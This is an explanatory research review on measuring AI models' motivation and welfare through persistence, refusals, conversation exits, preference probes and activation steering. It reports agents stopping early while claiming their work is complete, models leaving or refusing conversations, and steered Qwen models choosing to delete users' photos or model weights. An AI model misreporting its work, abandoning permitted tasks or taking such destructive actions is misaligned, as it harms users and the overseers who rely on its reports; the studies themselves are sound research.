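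In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what makes agents stop, using 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks. In these tasks, an agent can keep submitting improved versions until a deadline. About 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after a third of the available time. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Of the runs that ended this way, 87% closed with a claim that the work was complete.

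The models were often wrong to stop. Other runs of the same model on the same task, with similar scores at that point, gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average. This looks more like a habit of treating a submission as the end of a job than a decision that further work isn't worthwhile. Training on tasks that end with a submission could produce such a habit, though Zheng and colleagues did not test its cause.

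Early stopping can also make a model look less capable. The two models that stopped earliest gained the least per hour of allotted time but the most per hour of actual work. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both typically stopped after 21% of their time on these tasks, yet Gemini was by far the most persistent model in the payment experiment. Unlike retrying a payment, which only requires repeating an action, improving a program requires a new idea each time. An intervention that increases one kind of persistence may therefore not affect the other.

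Some agents stop early because they expect to run out of room in their context window, the amount of text they can process at once. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that this model left tasks incomplete when it believed the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. The problem went away when the company gave the model a window of a million tokens but let it use only 200,000. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour had disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5. In a model that still has it, an intervention that adds a long prompt could reduce persistence just by filling the window.

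### Agents that don't give up

Models can also persist for reasons other than strong motivation. The errors in the payment experiment included the words "Retry recommended", so a model that tried again was following advice. The advice can't easily explain why models tried harder for some recipients, since the setup was the same for all of them, but it may have raised all the counts. An intervention that made a model defer more to its tools could raise them further. Repeating the experiment with an error saying that the payment is permanently blocked would help measure this effect.

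A model may persist at a task even when it can tell that its efforts are futile. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a search tool that returned irrelevant text. After each result, the researchers asked the model in a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so that the question couldn't affect the original run. The models called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time but mostly kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, then answered only one of those questions on its own. When forced to answer, it got 114 right.

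A model may recognise that each result is useless without recognising that the search will fail. *BAGEN* (2026) reports that, on runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. But overoptimism can't fully explain the searching that Zhang and colleagues observed, because Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering over continuing.

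When Zhang and colleagues told the smaller models they had eight actions, they mostly answered on the eighth. When the limit was 16, the models moved their answers to the sixteenth and were no more accurate. If models are told a limit, the number of actions they take may therefore reflect little about their persistence beyond the limit itself.

Persistence is easier to interpret when there is an attractive alternative. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which the player fills a net with one kind of sea animal. Switching to another kind can be the better choice, but the player loses the progress made so far. The researchers estimated how much better switching had to be before the player was equally likely to switch or stay. An ideal player would have a value of 0. The average was 3.2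 for people, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, so the researchers couldn't calculate a value for it. It also filled fewer nets than people did. Its persistence worked against the goal of the game, so it is poor evidence that the model was strongly motivated to win.

### Raising the requirement

When a model gives up on a payment that never goes through, it may not care much about the payment, or it may have concluded that it can't succeed. Animal researchers avoid this ambiguity with a progressive-ratio schedule, in which work always earns a reward but each reward takes more work than the last. As *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) explains, an animal may have to respond 2 times for the first reward, then 4, 8, 16 and so on. Researchers use the point after which it stops working, called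 the break point, as a measure of its motivation.

In the measuring task that Everitt and colleagues used, each extra measurement also helps less than the one before. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement has a typical error of 0.8 cm. Averaging four measurements reduces the error to 0.4 cm, and averaging 16 reduces it to 0.2 cm. However, some weaker models got stuck in loops and repeated the same measurement, so a high number of measurements did not always reflect a decision to continue.

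A progressive-ratio test for the debugging model could offer a bug to fix as the reward and require the model to alphabetise more lists for each new bug. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer to keep this kind of tedious work short. Using new lists each time would make loops easier to spot. The experimenter would tell the model in advance how many lists each bug requires and that it is free to stop. Suppose that before training the model sorts 2, 4 and 8 lists but declines to sort 16, and after training it also sorts the 16 but declines 32. Its break point has risen from 8 to 16. Futility can't explain where it stopped, because every completed batch earned a bug. As in the trade-off tests, a second schedule with poems as the reward would check whether the change is specific to debugging.

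Doubling the number of lists required each round makes the requirement large within a few rounds, so fewer runs hit a cap, but the result is coarse. A break point of 16 means only that the model's limit is between 16 and 31 lists. The model has also already sorted 30 lists by the time it is asked to sort 32 more, so it might stop because its context window is filling up. Starting some sessions at the higher requirements would show whether the model stops at the same requirement when the session is short.

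## Refusals and ended conversations

A persistence test counts the work a model does before it stops. A model can also decline a task without starting it, or leave the conversation if the experimenter provides a way out. Either response could show that the model avoids the task or the user, or only that a rule applied. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and some tell their models when to leave.

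### Declining a task, a question or a conversation

If a user asks the debugging model to alphabetise 500 names and it says it would rather not, the refusal is fairly good evidence that the model avoids tedious work, because the task is harmless and well within its abilities. A refusal to write malware is harder to interpret. Training may have made the model avoid helping with crime in any way, or it may only have taught it to give a stock apology when it sees certain words. To find out, an experimenter can reword the request, or offer the malware alongside a harmless task and see which one the model picks.

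A model asked whether it prefers debugging or poetry may reply that, as an AI, it has no preferences. It may be indifferent, or it may have been trained to talk about itself this way and may still pick debugging whenever it has to choose a task. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, ran into this problem with Qwen 2.5 models, which, instead of doing the task, nearly always replied that an AI does not experience pain. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop doing this before the main experiment. They also noticed that models often add the denial but still do what the user asks, so software that treats every "As an AI" as a refusal will overcount refusals.

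Leaving a conversation is separate from refusing a request, because a model can do what the user asked and then leave, or refuse and stay. Leaving could show that the model avoids a user or a topic, not just one request. But the model may also leave because it was instructed to, or because it tends to use any tool that the prompt mentions.

### Offering a way out

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, compared three ways of offering an exit:

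- Tool: the model may call a tool if it "would prefer to switch to a new interaction".
- String: the system prompt says that the model may write SWITCHCONVERSATION at any time.
- Check-in: after each reply, a temporary message announces a well-being check and asks the model to answer with one emoji to continue or another to leave. The researchers then delete this exchange and carry on.

In each case the prompt included a note that the answer would not affect the current conversation. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes acted as if it would. In one run it called the tool 13 times, concluded that the tool didn't work, and wrote the story the user had asked for.

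Ensign and colleagues first had three open models continue real conversations between users and ChatGPT models. Depending on the model and the method, the models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations. The researchers think the true range is closer to 0.06% to 7%, for two reasons. Models left up to four times as often when the transcript contained another model's replies instead of their own. Also, 22% of Qwen's exits in the check-ins (1,852 of 8,319) were mistakes. Qwen mistook the check-in for more text to translate when the user had asked for a translation, or for the missing document when the user had forgotten to attach one.

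To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages in 163 categories, such as disgusting topics, requests for malware and questions about whether the model fears being shut down. They ran each message ten times with each method. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. These figures don't estimate how often models would leave ordinary conversations, because 1,460 of the messages are harmful requests. BailBench also leaves out abusive users.

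Rates this low make exits an insensitive measure. An experimenter would need about 2,300 conversations before the intervention and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. Rewording a prompt mostly changed how often models left, but switching between exit methods (the tool, the string and the check-in) also changed which messages they left in response to. An effect is therefore much more convincing if it appears with two methods than if it appears with one.

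### Exits without aversion

Some models leave for reasons that have little to do with the conversation. On 59 neutral prompts, Hermes 3 3B, a small version of Llama, left 59% of the time when the check-in listed leaving first and 11% when it listed continuing first. Qwen2.5-7B left some conversations after users correctly pointed out its errors, and its stated reason was that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. Some models often left when a user mentioned writer's block. *The LLM Has Left the Chat*, a forum post on the study, attributes this partly to small models confusing themselves with the user. An intervention could lower a model's exit rate just by making it less confused.

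A useful control for an exit option is a tool that does nothing relevant. When Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that produced a random word, the model used it to avoid awkward requests. If a model calls such a tool as often as it exits, its exits are not evidence that it wants to leave.

### Leaving without refusing

In the real conversations, between 0% and 13% contained an exit but no refusal. On BailBench the figure was below 2% for most models. With the tool and the string, the researchers could not observe the two responses together, because a model that leaves may write nothing else. They used an approximation for each message and averaged the results:

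P(leaves without refusing) ≈ P(leaves) × P(does not refuse)

The second probability came from separate runs in which the model had no option to leave. The formula is exact only if leaving and refusing are independent. If a model leaves in half of its runs and refuses in half, the formula gives 25%, but the true figure could be anything from 0% to 50%.

In the study, editing Qwen3-8B to suppress refusals raised its rate of leaving without refusing from 3% to as much as 31%. But this rate is the exit rate multiplied by the share of cases in which the model doesn't refuse, so it rises whenever refusals fall, even if the model leaves as often as before. For a model that leaves 30% of the time and refuses 90% of the time, the rate is 3%, and if the model stops refusing, it becomes 30%. Experimenters should therefore check the exit rate on its own. With the check-in, two of the three edited versions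 left less often, which suggests that refusing and leaving partly share a cause.

Refusals and ended conversations don't share all their causes. When a user asked for help covering up a bomb in a crowded building, the model refused but stayed in the conversation. Ensign and colleagues attribute this to the model still being able to talk the user out of it. If they are right, a model can stay in a conversation to achieve a goal, so a low exit rate doesn't show that it has no aversion to the conversation.

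### Claude's exits and task preferences

In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models end chats in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes the tests behind the decision. In these tests, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users, mostly when the users persisted after repeated refusals.

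In the apps, Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. It must not end a chat if someone may be at imminent risk. The number of chats it ends therefore depends on how often these conditions arise and how closely Claude follows the rules. If an intervention led Claude to try redirecting users one more time, Claude would end fewer chats even if it were just as averse to them.

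The rule about people at risk could also keep a model in conversations that it disfavours. *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 Center for AI Safety study with the same title as the philosophical paper on language agents, scores kinds of conversation by how much models favour them. Conversations with users in crisis score −1.34, close to jailbreak attempts at −1.63, while coding and debugging score +0.70. The study also reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can, but a model that obeys a rule like Anthropic's would not try to end a conversation with a user in crisis.

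It is also unclear what leaving means for a model. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) argue in Lawfare that ending a chat could be like unintended suicide. Ensign and colleagues wrote "switch to a new interaction" because they worried that mentioning the end of the conversation would discourage models from leaving. But when they tested "end this chat", some models left more often.

Anthropic also tests which tasks its models prefer and reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), Anthropic had models compare pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks, according to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the card. The best predictors of a model's preferences were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Mythos Preview's preferences correlated with difficulty more than any other tested model's, and it was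 the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so the first two predictors could reflect the same training as refusals, but a rule about refusing harmful requests would not explain a preference for difficult tasks.

The interviews in the system cards are weaker evidence about ending conversations. The companion notes, *Section 5: Model Welfare Assessment*, list the lack of an exit tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among Mythos Preview's most consistent concerns. But the interviewers had given the model internal documents and a draft of the report, which may have suggested the topic. Its successor, Mythos 5, wished for the ability to leave abusive users, but *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* points out that it already had this ability. Giving a model the tool and counting how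 often it leaves would be more informative than asking whether it wants one.

### Models that change their own activations

A model might change its own activations instead of leaving a conversation. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, Black and Bloom (2026) of UK AISI gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B tools to steer their own activations along directions with names such as "focused", "creative" and "dumbed_down". In about 1,000 runs of ordinary maths problems, neither model used the tools unless the prompt required it. They then simulated a user who rejected every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds. Qwen3-8B steered itself in up to 68% of these runs, while Qwen3-32B's rate stayed below 10%.

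This was a two- or three-day hackathon project, and the cause of the behaviour is unclear. Qwen3-8B used the tools in about 10% of runs with a neutral or aggressive user and about 70% with a sarcastic one. A reaction to hostility in general should have raised tool use with the aggressive user too. The model mostly picked "focused" and "creative", so it may have been trying to get the answer right, but most of the available tools were of this kind. Its second most frequent pick was "dumbed_down", which it had almost never chosen when free to explore.

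In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered OLMo-2-32B along a direction derived from descriptions of distress and similar states. They gave the model a tool to remove the steering but didn't tell it what the steering did. The model removed the steering more often when it was stronger, and significantly more often than it removed steering in random directions. A general habit of calling tools can't explain that difference, but the model may have been reacting to the gloomy text it had just written.

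An experimenter who records only exits can miss a large effect of steering. Tagliabue and colleagues steered a Qwen 2.5 model along a direction associated with pain and offered it pairs of buttons. The share of trials in which the model chose to delete the user's photos instead of turning on a lamp rose from 0% to 83%, but the share in which it chose to end the conversation instead of continuing rose only from 0% to 4%.

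*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) objects that a model's willingness to end unpleasant conversations is little evidence of how well it will do a task or whether it will cheat. An experimenter studying how a model debugs code would learn more by offering it an exit tool during debugging sessions than in conversations with abusive users.

### When refusals replace one of the choices

Dropping refusals from the data can create an apparent effect. Suppose an experimenter offers a model 100 choices between task X and another task, before and after an intervention.

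| | Picks X | Picks the other task | Refuses | Share of X among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| After | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% |

The share of X among the answers rises from 60% to 100%, although the model picks X no more often than before. The intervention may have made the model averse to the other task, or taught it to refuse when a prompt mentions that task. The counts don't show a stronger preference for X.

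An honest report would give all the counts and the range of results that the missing answers allow. If the model would have picked the other task in all 40 refused trials, the share of X would be 60%. If it would have picked X in all 40, the share would be 100%. With x choices of X and r refusals in n trials,

x/n ≤ share of X ≤ (x + r)/n

The change therefore lies between 0 and 40 percentage points. Refusals before the intervention widen this range. If the model had initially chosen X 54 times, chosen the other task 36 times and refused 10 times, its initial share for X would lie between 54% and 64%. The change could then be anywhere from −4 to +46 points, so we would not know whether the share rose or fell. These bounds account only for the missing answers. Random variation adds a margin of about ten points either way to a share of 60% in 100 trials.

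More data can narrow the range. The experimenter could have the model choose between X and a third task that it doesn't refuse. If the model chooses X no more often than it did before the intervention, the intervention probably changed its response to the task first paired with X and not to X itself.

Excluding refusals can still bias a comparison when the refusal rate is the same before and after an intervention. Suppose a model would pick task X in 60 of 100 trials if it had to answer, both before and after the intervention, but refuses 20 trials each time. If the refusals before the intervention replace choices of X, X's share of the answers is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the refusals after the intervention replace choices of the other task, X's share is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

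Dropping whole models can bias a comparison in the same way. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about the same outcomes in several formats, which produced usable answers between 71.9% and 92.3% of the time. The main analysis excluded three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, because they gave too few usable answers, so its results describe only the models that answered readily.

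### How to count refusals

A refusal rate works well as the main outcome when the experimenter wants to know what a model avoids, the task is harmless and within the model's abilities, and the prompt explicitly allows the model to decline. If a model declines 30 of 100 sorting jobs before training and 10 afterwards, it has become more willing to sort. The experimenter should also check its refusal rate on other tasks, because a similar fall would suggest that training made the model more compliant in general.

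When the outcome is a choice, a rating or a number of attempts, refusals need a separate category so that a refusal to rate debugging isn't counted as a rating of zero, or a refusal to choose as a vote for the other task. Exits and unreadable answers should have their own categories too, since an unreadable answer may only mean the model misunderstood the format.

Experimenters should never drop refusals from a comparison between conditions, even when there are few of them. Automatic retries can drop them unnoticed. In the example above, a script that repeated each refused question until the model picked a task might record 100 choices of X and no refusals. Retrying after a server error is usually harmless, because the error rarely depends on what the model would have picked.

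## Reading motivation from a model's activations

A model that refuses to choose between two tasks still processes both, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record its activations. A preference probe predicts each task's utility from those activations. If the predicted utility of debugging rises after an intervention, the model may have come to favour debugging. But the probe may be responding to something else that changed, such as the tone of the prompt, or to a feature of the activations that doesn't affect what the model does.

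### Building a preference probe

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues built probes for two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, in four steps:

1. Fit utilities. The model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to do, from a pool of 6,000 that included ordinary user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. The researchers put each pair in random order and fitted a utility to each task.
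2. Record activations. They showed the model each task and recorded the activations in one layer at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Gemma, this gives 5,376 numbers per task.
3. Fit a linear predictor. They used 4,000 tasks to find a weight for each of those numbers. Together, the weights define a direction in the space of activations.
4. Test the predictor on tasks it was not fitted to, including tasks on unfamiliar topics.

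The predictor has the form

predicted utility = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If a task had only two activations, 0.5 and 2, with weights 1 and 0.3 and b = −0.2, its predicted utility would be 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.9.

With more weights than tasks, a probe could match all 4,000 utilities exactly and still predict new ones badly. Gilg and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which minimises

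Σ(μ − w·x − b)² + α|w|²

where μ is a task's fitted utility. The second term penalises large weights, and the researchers set its strength, α, using another 1,000 tasks.

On unseen tasks, the predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, so the probes accounted for about 75% and 89% of the variation. Results on the data used for fitting can greatly overstate performance. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) selected the single neurons that best distinguished a concept, and the separation fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2 on new examples.

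A probe could do well on unseen tasks by learning only which topics the model prefers, such as creative writing over harmful requests. To test this, Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe to 13 of 14 topics and used it to predict utilities in the remaining one. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. The researchers also fitted a probe to the output of a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers. The encoder represents a task's content but doesn't choose between tasks. Both preference probes predicted utilities better than the encoder probe, by a wider margin on unfamiliar topics. So the preference probes pick up information that the encoder probe doesn't, although this might be because Gemma and Qwen represent the content in more useful detail.

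None of these tests can show that the utilities measure motivation correctly. The probe learns to predict the model's choices, even where those choices are a poor measure of motivation. If a cue such as the word "bug" drives the choices, a good probe will find the activations that respond to the word. Random errors matter less because they mostly average out over thousands of tasks. These include errors from a habit of choosing the option in a particular position, as long as the options in each pair are in random order.

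The probe also depends on which tasks are in the pool. Gilg and colleagues left out Alpaca, a set of short instructions, and refitted the utilities and the probe. The utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93 with the originals), but the probe's direction turned by about 45 degrees.

### Changing the preference but not the task

A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes how much the model favours it. Gilg and colleagues added prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". On tasks about cheese, changes in the probe's scores correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. They also gave the model conflicting preferences, for example by telling it that it loves cheese but finds maths tedious, then offering it a maths problem about cheese. Although the prompt doesn't specify which preference should take priority, changes in scores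 and choices still correlated at 0.88.

One test used a prompt that gave Gemma an evil persona that enjoyed cruelty. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and followed each request with a response that fulfilled it. On average, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under Gemma's usual assistant persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona.

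The text encoder received the same conversations, including the persona description. Its probe also scored harmful versions lower for the assistant, by 3.23 points, and still scored them 1.01 points lower under the evil persona. If the wording alone could reverse the scores, the encoder's scores might well have reversed too. Adding a persona is not enough to reverse them either, since the persona of an AI that believes it has experiences only narrowed the gap in Gemma's scores.

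However, the reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the reading after the response. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at either point, the evil persona shrank the gap to nearly zero without reversing it. The probe also predicts the evil persona's choices poorly. Its scores correlate with that persona's utilities at 0.24, which accounts for only 6% of the variation. This is still better than the −0.15 from assuming the persona shares the assistant's preferences.

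The probe also gives true statements higher scores than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. This fits the earlier finding in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) that one direction represents both what a model treats as good and what it accepts as true. A higher score for a debugging task could therefore mean that the model found the bug report more believable. Comparing scores for accurate and inaccurate versions of the same report would show how much this affects the scores.

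Reusing a probe is harder after fine-tuning than after a change of prompt. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the original probe's scores correlated with the new model's utilities at −0.10, although a probe fitted to the new model reached 0.71. The original probe did carry over, at least in part, to 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to have characters such as "sarcastic" and "loving". In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe for truth that worked in one context failed in another, but a probe fitted to a mixture of contexts recovered the truth perfectly. So if a probe's score for debugging stays flat after fine-tuning, the preference may have stayed the same, or the model may now represent it in a way the probe doesn't detect. Refitting the probe requires thousands of new choices, which would themselves show whether the preference had changed. Checking the old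 probe against a few hundred new choices before relying on it takes less work.

### Steering as a test of the readout

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three claims about a property. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on inputs like those it was fitted on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works when the experimenter changes the input in a way that changes the property. It is steerable if moving the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's decisions to match. The preference probes passed the first two tests, at least for changes made by prompts. Passing those tests doesn't establish steerability, because a probe can accurately predict a property even if moving the activations along its direction doesn't change the model's decisions.

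In the third test, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from the activations for the other. They tested 150 pairs in both orders. At the strongest setting, the model picked the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it picked the same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the result.

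The swing from 1% to 99% comes from steering the two tasks in opposite directions. Steering only one task produced about half the swing. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so the endpoints are exploratory. The effect is still very large, and obedience to the prompt doesn't fully explain it, because under the evil persona, steering could make Gemma choose a harmless task against its instructions.

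The same method failed in Qwen. Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but steering along its direction changed the choice rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used just 10 pairs, but much stronger steering didn't help either. Qwen sends each token through only some parts of its network, which may make steering in a single layer less effective.

Even in Gemma, the probe predicted preferences most accurately at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23. Gilg and colleagues also copied the activations at the end of one prompt into a run with the same two tasks in reverse order. This often reversed the model's choice at layers 28 to 34 but almost never from layer 35 onwards, even though a probe can still predict preferences from those later layers.

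Removing the direction from Gemma's activations changed 1% to 2% of its choices, while removing a random direction changed 4% to 25%. The researchers suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so removing this one has little effect. Steering therefore shows that the direction can control choices, but not that the model normally relies on it.

The direction affects more than choices between tasks. Steering Gemma along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and steering the other way made the model refuse harmless ones. This is a reason for caution in using the score to measure how much a model likes particular tasks, because training that only made the model less inclined to refuse might also raise the score.

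### The best direction for reading is often not the best for steering

Sadeghi and Becker explain why an accurate probe can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose one activation rises when a model favours a task but also when the task is long, and a second activation rises only with length. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels out length and leaves the preference. Steering along the probe's direction would then also push down the second activation, which has nothing to do with preference, and this may disturb how the model handles long tasks.

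The usual alternative is the mean difference, the average activation for one class of examples minus the average for the other. In this example, if favoured and disfavoured tasks are equally long on average, the mean difference changes only the first activation. It makes a worse probe, because length still affects the score, but a better direction for steering.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

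w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how the activations vary together within each class, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δμ unchanged. When λ is small, the formula corrects for shared variation such as length. When λ is very large, w points along the mean difference. For a fair comparison, the researchers adjusted the strength of each direction so that all changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

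They tested three models on truthfulness and on positive versus negative sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction changed the models' answers 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well, and directions between them did better.

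Neither concept is a preference between tasks, but the result suggests another explanation for the failure in Qwen, which is that Gilg and colleagues steered with the probe's direction. It would be worth steering instead with the difference between Qwen's average activations for tasks it favours and for tasks it doesn't.

Other studies have found larger gaps between reading and steering. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which tested medical questions, the correlation between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question was −0.002. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which directions reliably change how a model does a task, but researchers learn nothing about the task when they translate activations into words using the model's own output layer. So a probe may still measure something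 when steering fails, and a model may have a preference that researchers can't read from its activations.

### A pain direction, and a button that offers no relief

Researchers can also find a direction without using any choices. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., Anthropic, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations across stories about different emotions and found directions for 171 emotion concepts. According to Berg and Kaiser, these directions predicted the model's preferences, and steering along them changed those preferences. This is useful independent evidence because errors in the choices can't have shaped the directions. But a direction taken from stories may represent the idea of an emotion even if nothing like that emotion is affecting the model.

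Tagliabue and colleagues did something similar for pain in 25 open models. They used 200 sentences, half about physical, emotional, social, moral or cognitive pain, and half controls about related things such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, then removed the patterns that varied most among the controls. The resulting direction distinguished the two groups well in every model. With naturally worded sentences, a random pain sentence scored higher than a random control at least 93% of the time.

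How distinct the pain direction is from other bad feelings depends on how the researchers calculate it. When they subtracted the controls, its similarity to a direction for negative emotion was 0.21, where 1 would mean the two were identical. When they instead compared sentences about pain and sentences about negative emotion with neutral ones, the similarity was 0.77. The first figure is lower because subtracting the controls removed much of what pain shares with other negative emotions.

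To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers steered three fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models along it and offered them pairs of buttons. In one pair, the first button "relieves your pain" but deletes the user's poems and photos of their children, while the second flips a switch connected to nothing. The 32-billion-parameter model picked the first button 55% of the time with steering and never without it. This resembles the way an animal accepts a loss to escape pain.

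The table shows what happened when they changed the buttons. It gives the share of first choices for the first option in each pair.

| First option, second option | No steering | Random direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve pain, do nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% |
| Relieve pain and delete photos, do nothing | 0% | 15% | 55% |
| Delete photos, do nothing | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Delete photos, turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 83% |
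| Delete photos, delete spam | 0% | 19% | 94% |

Escape can't be the main explanation, because the model deleted the photos more often when the button offered no relief (third row). Steering also made the model less likely to choose relief with no downside (first row), which is further evidence against escape. In the tests without relief, steered models chose to delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering.

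Comparing real and fake relief would have been misleading without a random direction as a control. On the harmful buttons, the two larger models usually pressed the same button again if the first press had left the steering on, and did so much less often if it had turned the steering off. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, this difference was almost as large with a random direction (52 percentage points) as with the pain direction (58), so the model was responding to whether any steering was on.

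Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the model's avoidance of harm. That fits the results better than escape does, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model that no longer cared about harm would have no reason to choose the photos over the spam folder 94% of the time. When the researchers asked the steered model which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. Steering may make the model name the harmful option whatever the question is, so its choices aren't good evidence that it prefers harm.

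The effect is partly specific to pain. Steering with a sadness direction led the model to delete the photos 59% of the time when the alternative did nothing, but only 10% of the time when the alternative was the lamp. At half the steering strength the effect mostly disappeared, and at one and a half times the strength the model's choices depended on which button came first.

Such sensitivity is common. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that stronger interventions push a model further towards a concept but make its output less coherent and less relevant to the task. Experimenters should therefore test basic competence at the strength they use. With pain steering, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen still answered 99.6% of simple two-option questions correctly. The 72-billion-parameter version's score fell from 100% to 76.5%, so some of its harmful choices may be mistakes.

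Steering can also create states that don't occur naturally. The pain direction becomes more active when users insult or dismiss a model. But in 140 such conversations, Tagliabue and colleagues gave the unsteered model 560 chances to press the button that only deletes photos, and it never did. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) raises the general problem that two interventions can produce the same behaviour through different internal states. A steered model's choices may therefore be poor evidence of what it would do when the same direction becomes active in an ordinary conversation.

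### Steering along a direction and then reading it

It is tempting to steer a model towards a preference and then use the probe to check whether the preference changed. But if the experimenter adds c times the probe's weights to the activations, the new score is

w·(x + cw) + b = w·x + b + c|w|²

Steering a model by adding c times a linear probe's weights, w, to its activations raises the probe's score by c|w|², whatever the model is doing. If the weights are 3 and 4, |w|² is 25, and steering with c = 0.1 adds 2.5 to the score for debugging, poetry and tax forms. Taking the reading in a later layer doesn't solve the problem, because each layer adds its output to the earlier activations, and much of the added vector is still there.

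Such a reading can confirm that the steering changed the activations as intended. Tagliabue and colleagues used one to check that the working button turned the pain direction off and the fake one didn't. But the reading can't also be the outcome measure. The same applies to fine-tuning that rewards a model for a high probe score.

One partial remedy is to have the steered model write a text, then take the score from the activations of an unsteered copy as it reads that text. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) used this method. In one test, steering raised the score by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge comparing the steered and unsteered texts rated them the same 95% to 98% of the time. Because the copy reading the texts wasn't steered, the texts must have differed in some way, but the score can't show whether the difference matters.

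Berg and Kaiser avoid the circularity by measuring a choice made after the steering has stopped. A model wrote about its visits to two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without steering. The researchers then had it process the finished text again and steered it along a positive or negative direction during the passages about one of the zones. Language models store intermediate results from earlier text so that they don't have to compute them again, and here only those stored results differed between conditions. Finally, with the steering off, the model chose a zone. The outcome was

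log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

compared with the same quantity when the model processed the text without any steering.

In five of seven models, positive steering made the zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so, and stronger steering generally had a larger effect. Random directions and directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor, had much smaller effects. The visible text was identical in every condition, so the effect can't have come from gloomy or cheerful words that the models wrote under steering.

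When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the model passed the control that the steered Qwen model had failed by naming the same button as both better and worse. However, steering during passages about another person's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during passages about its own visits. The model seems to have learned that a zone was good or bad rather than that it had felt good or bad there.

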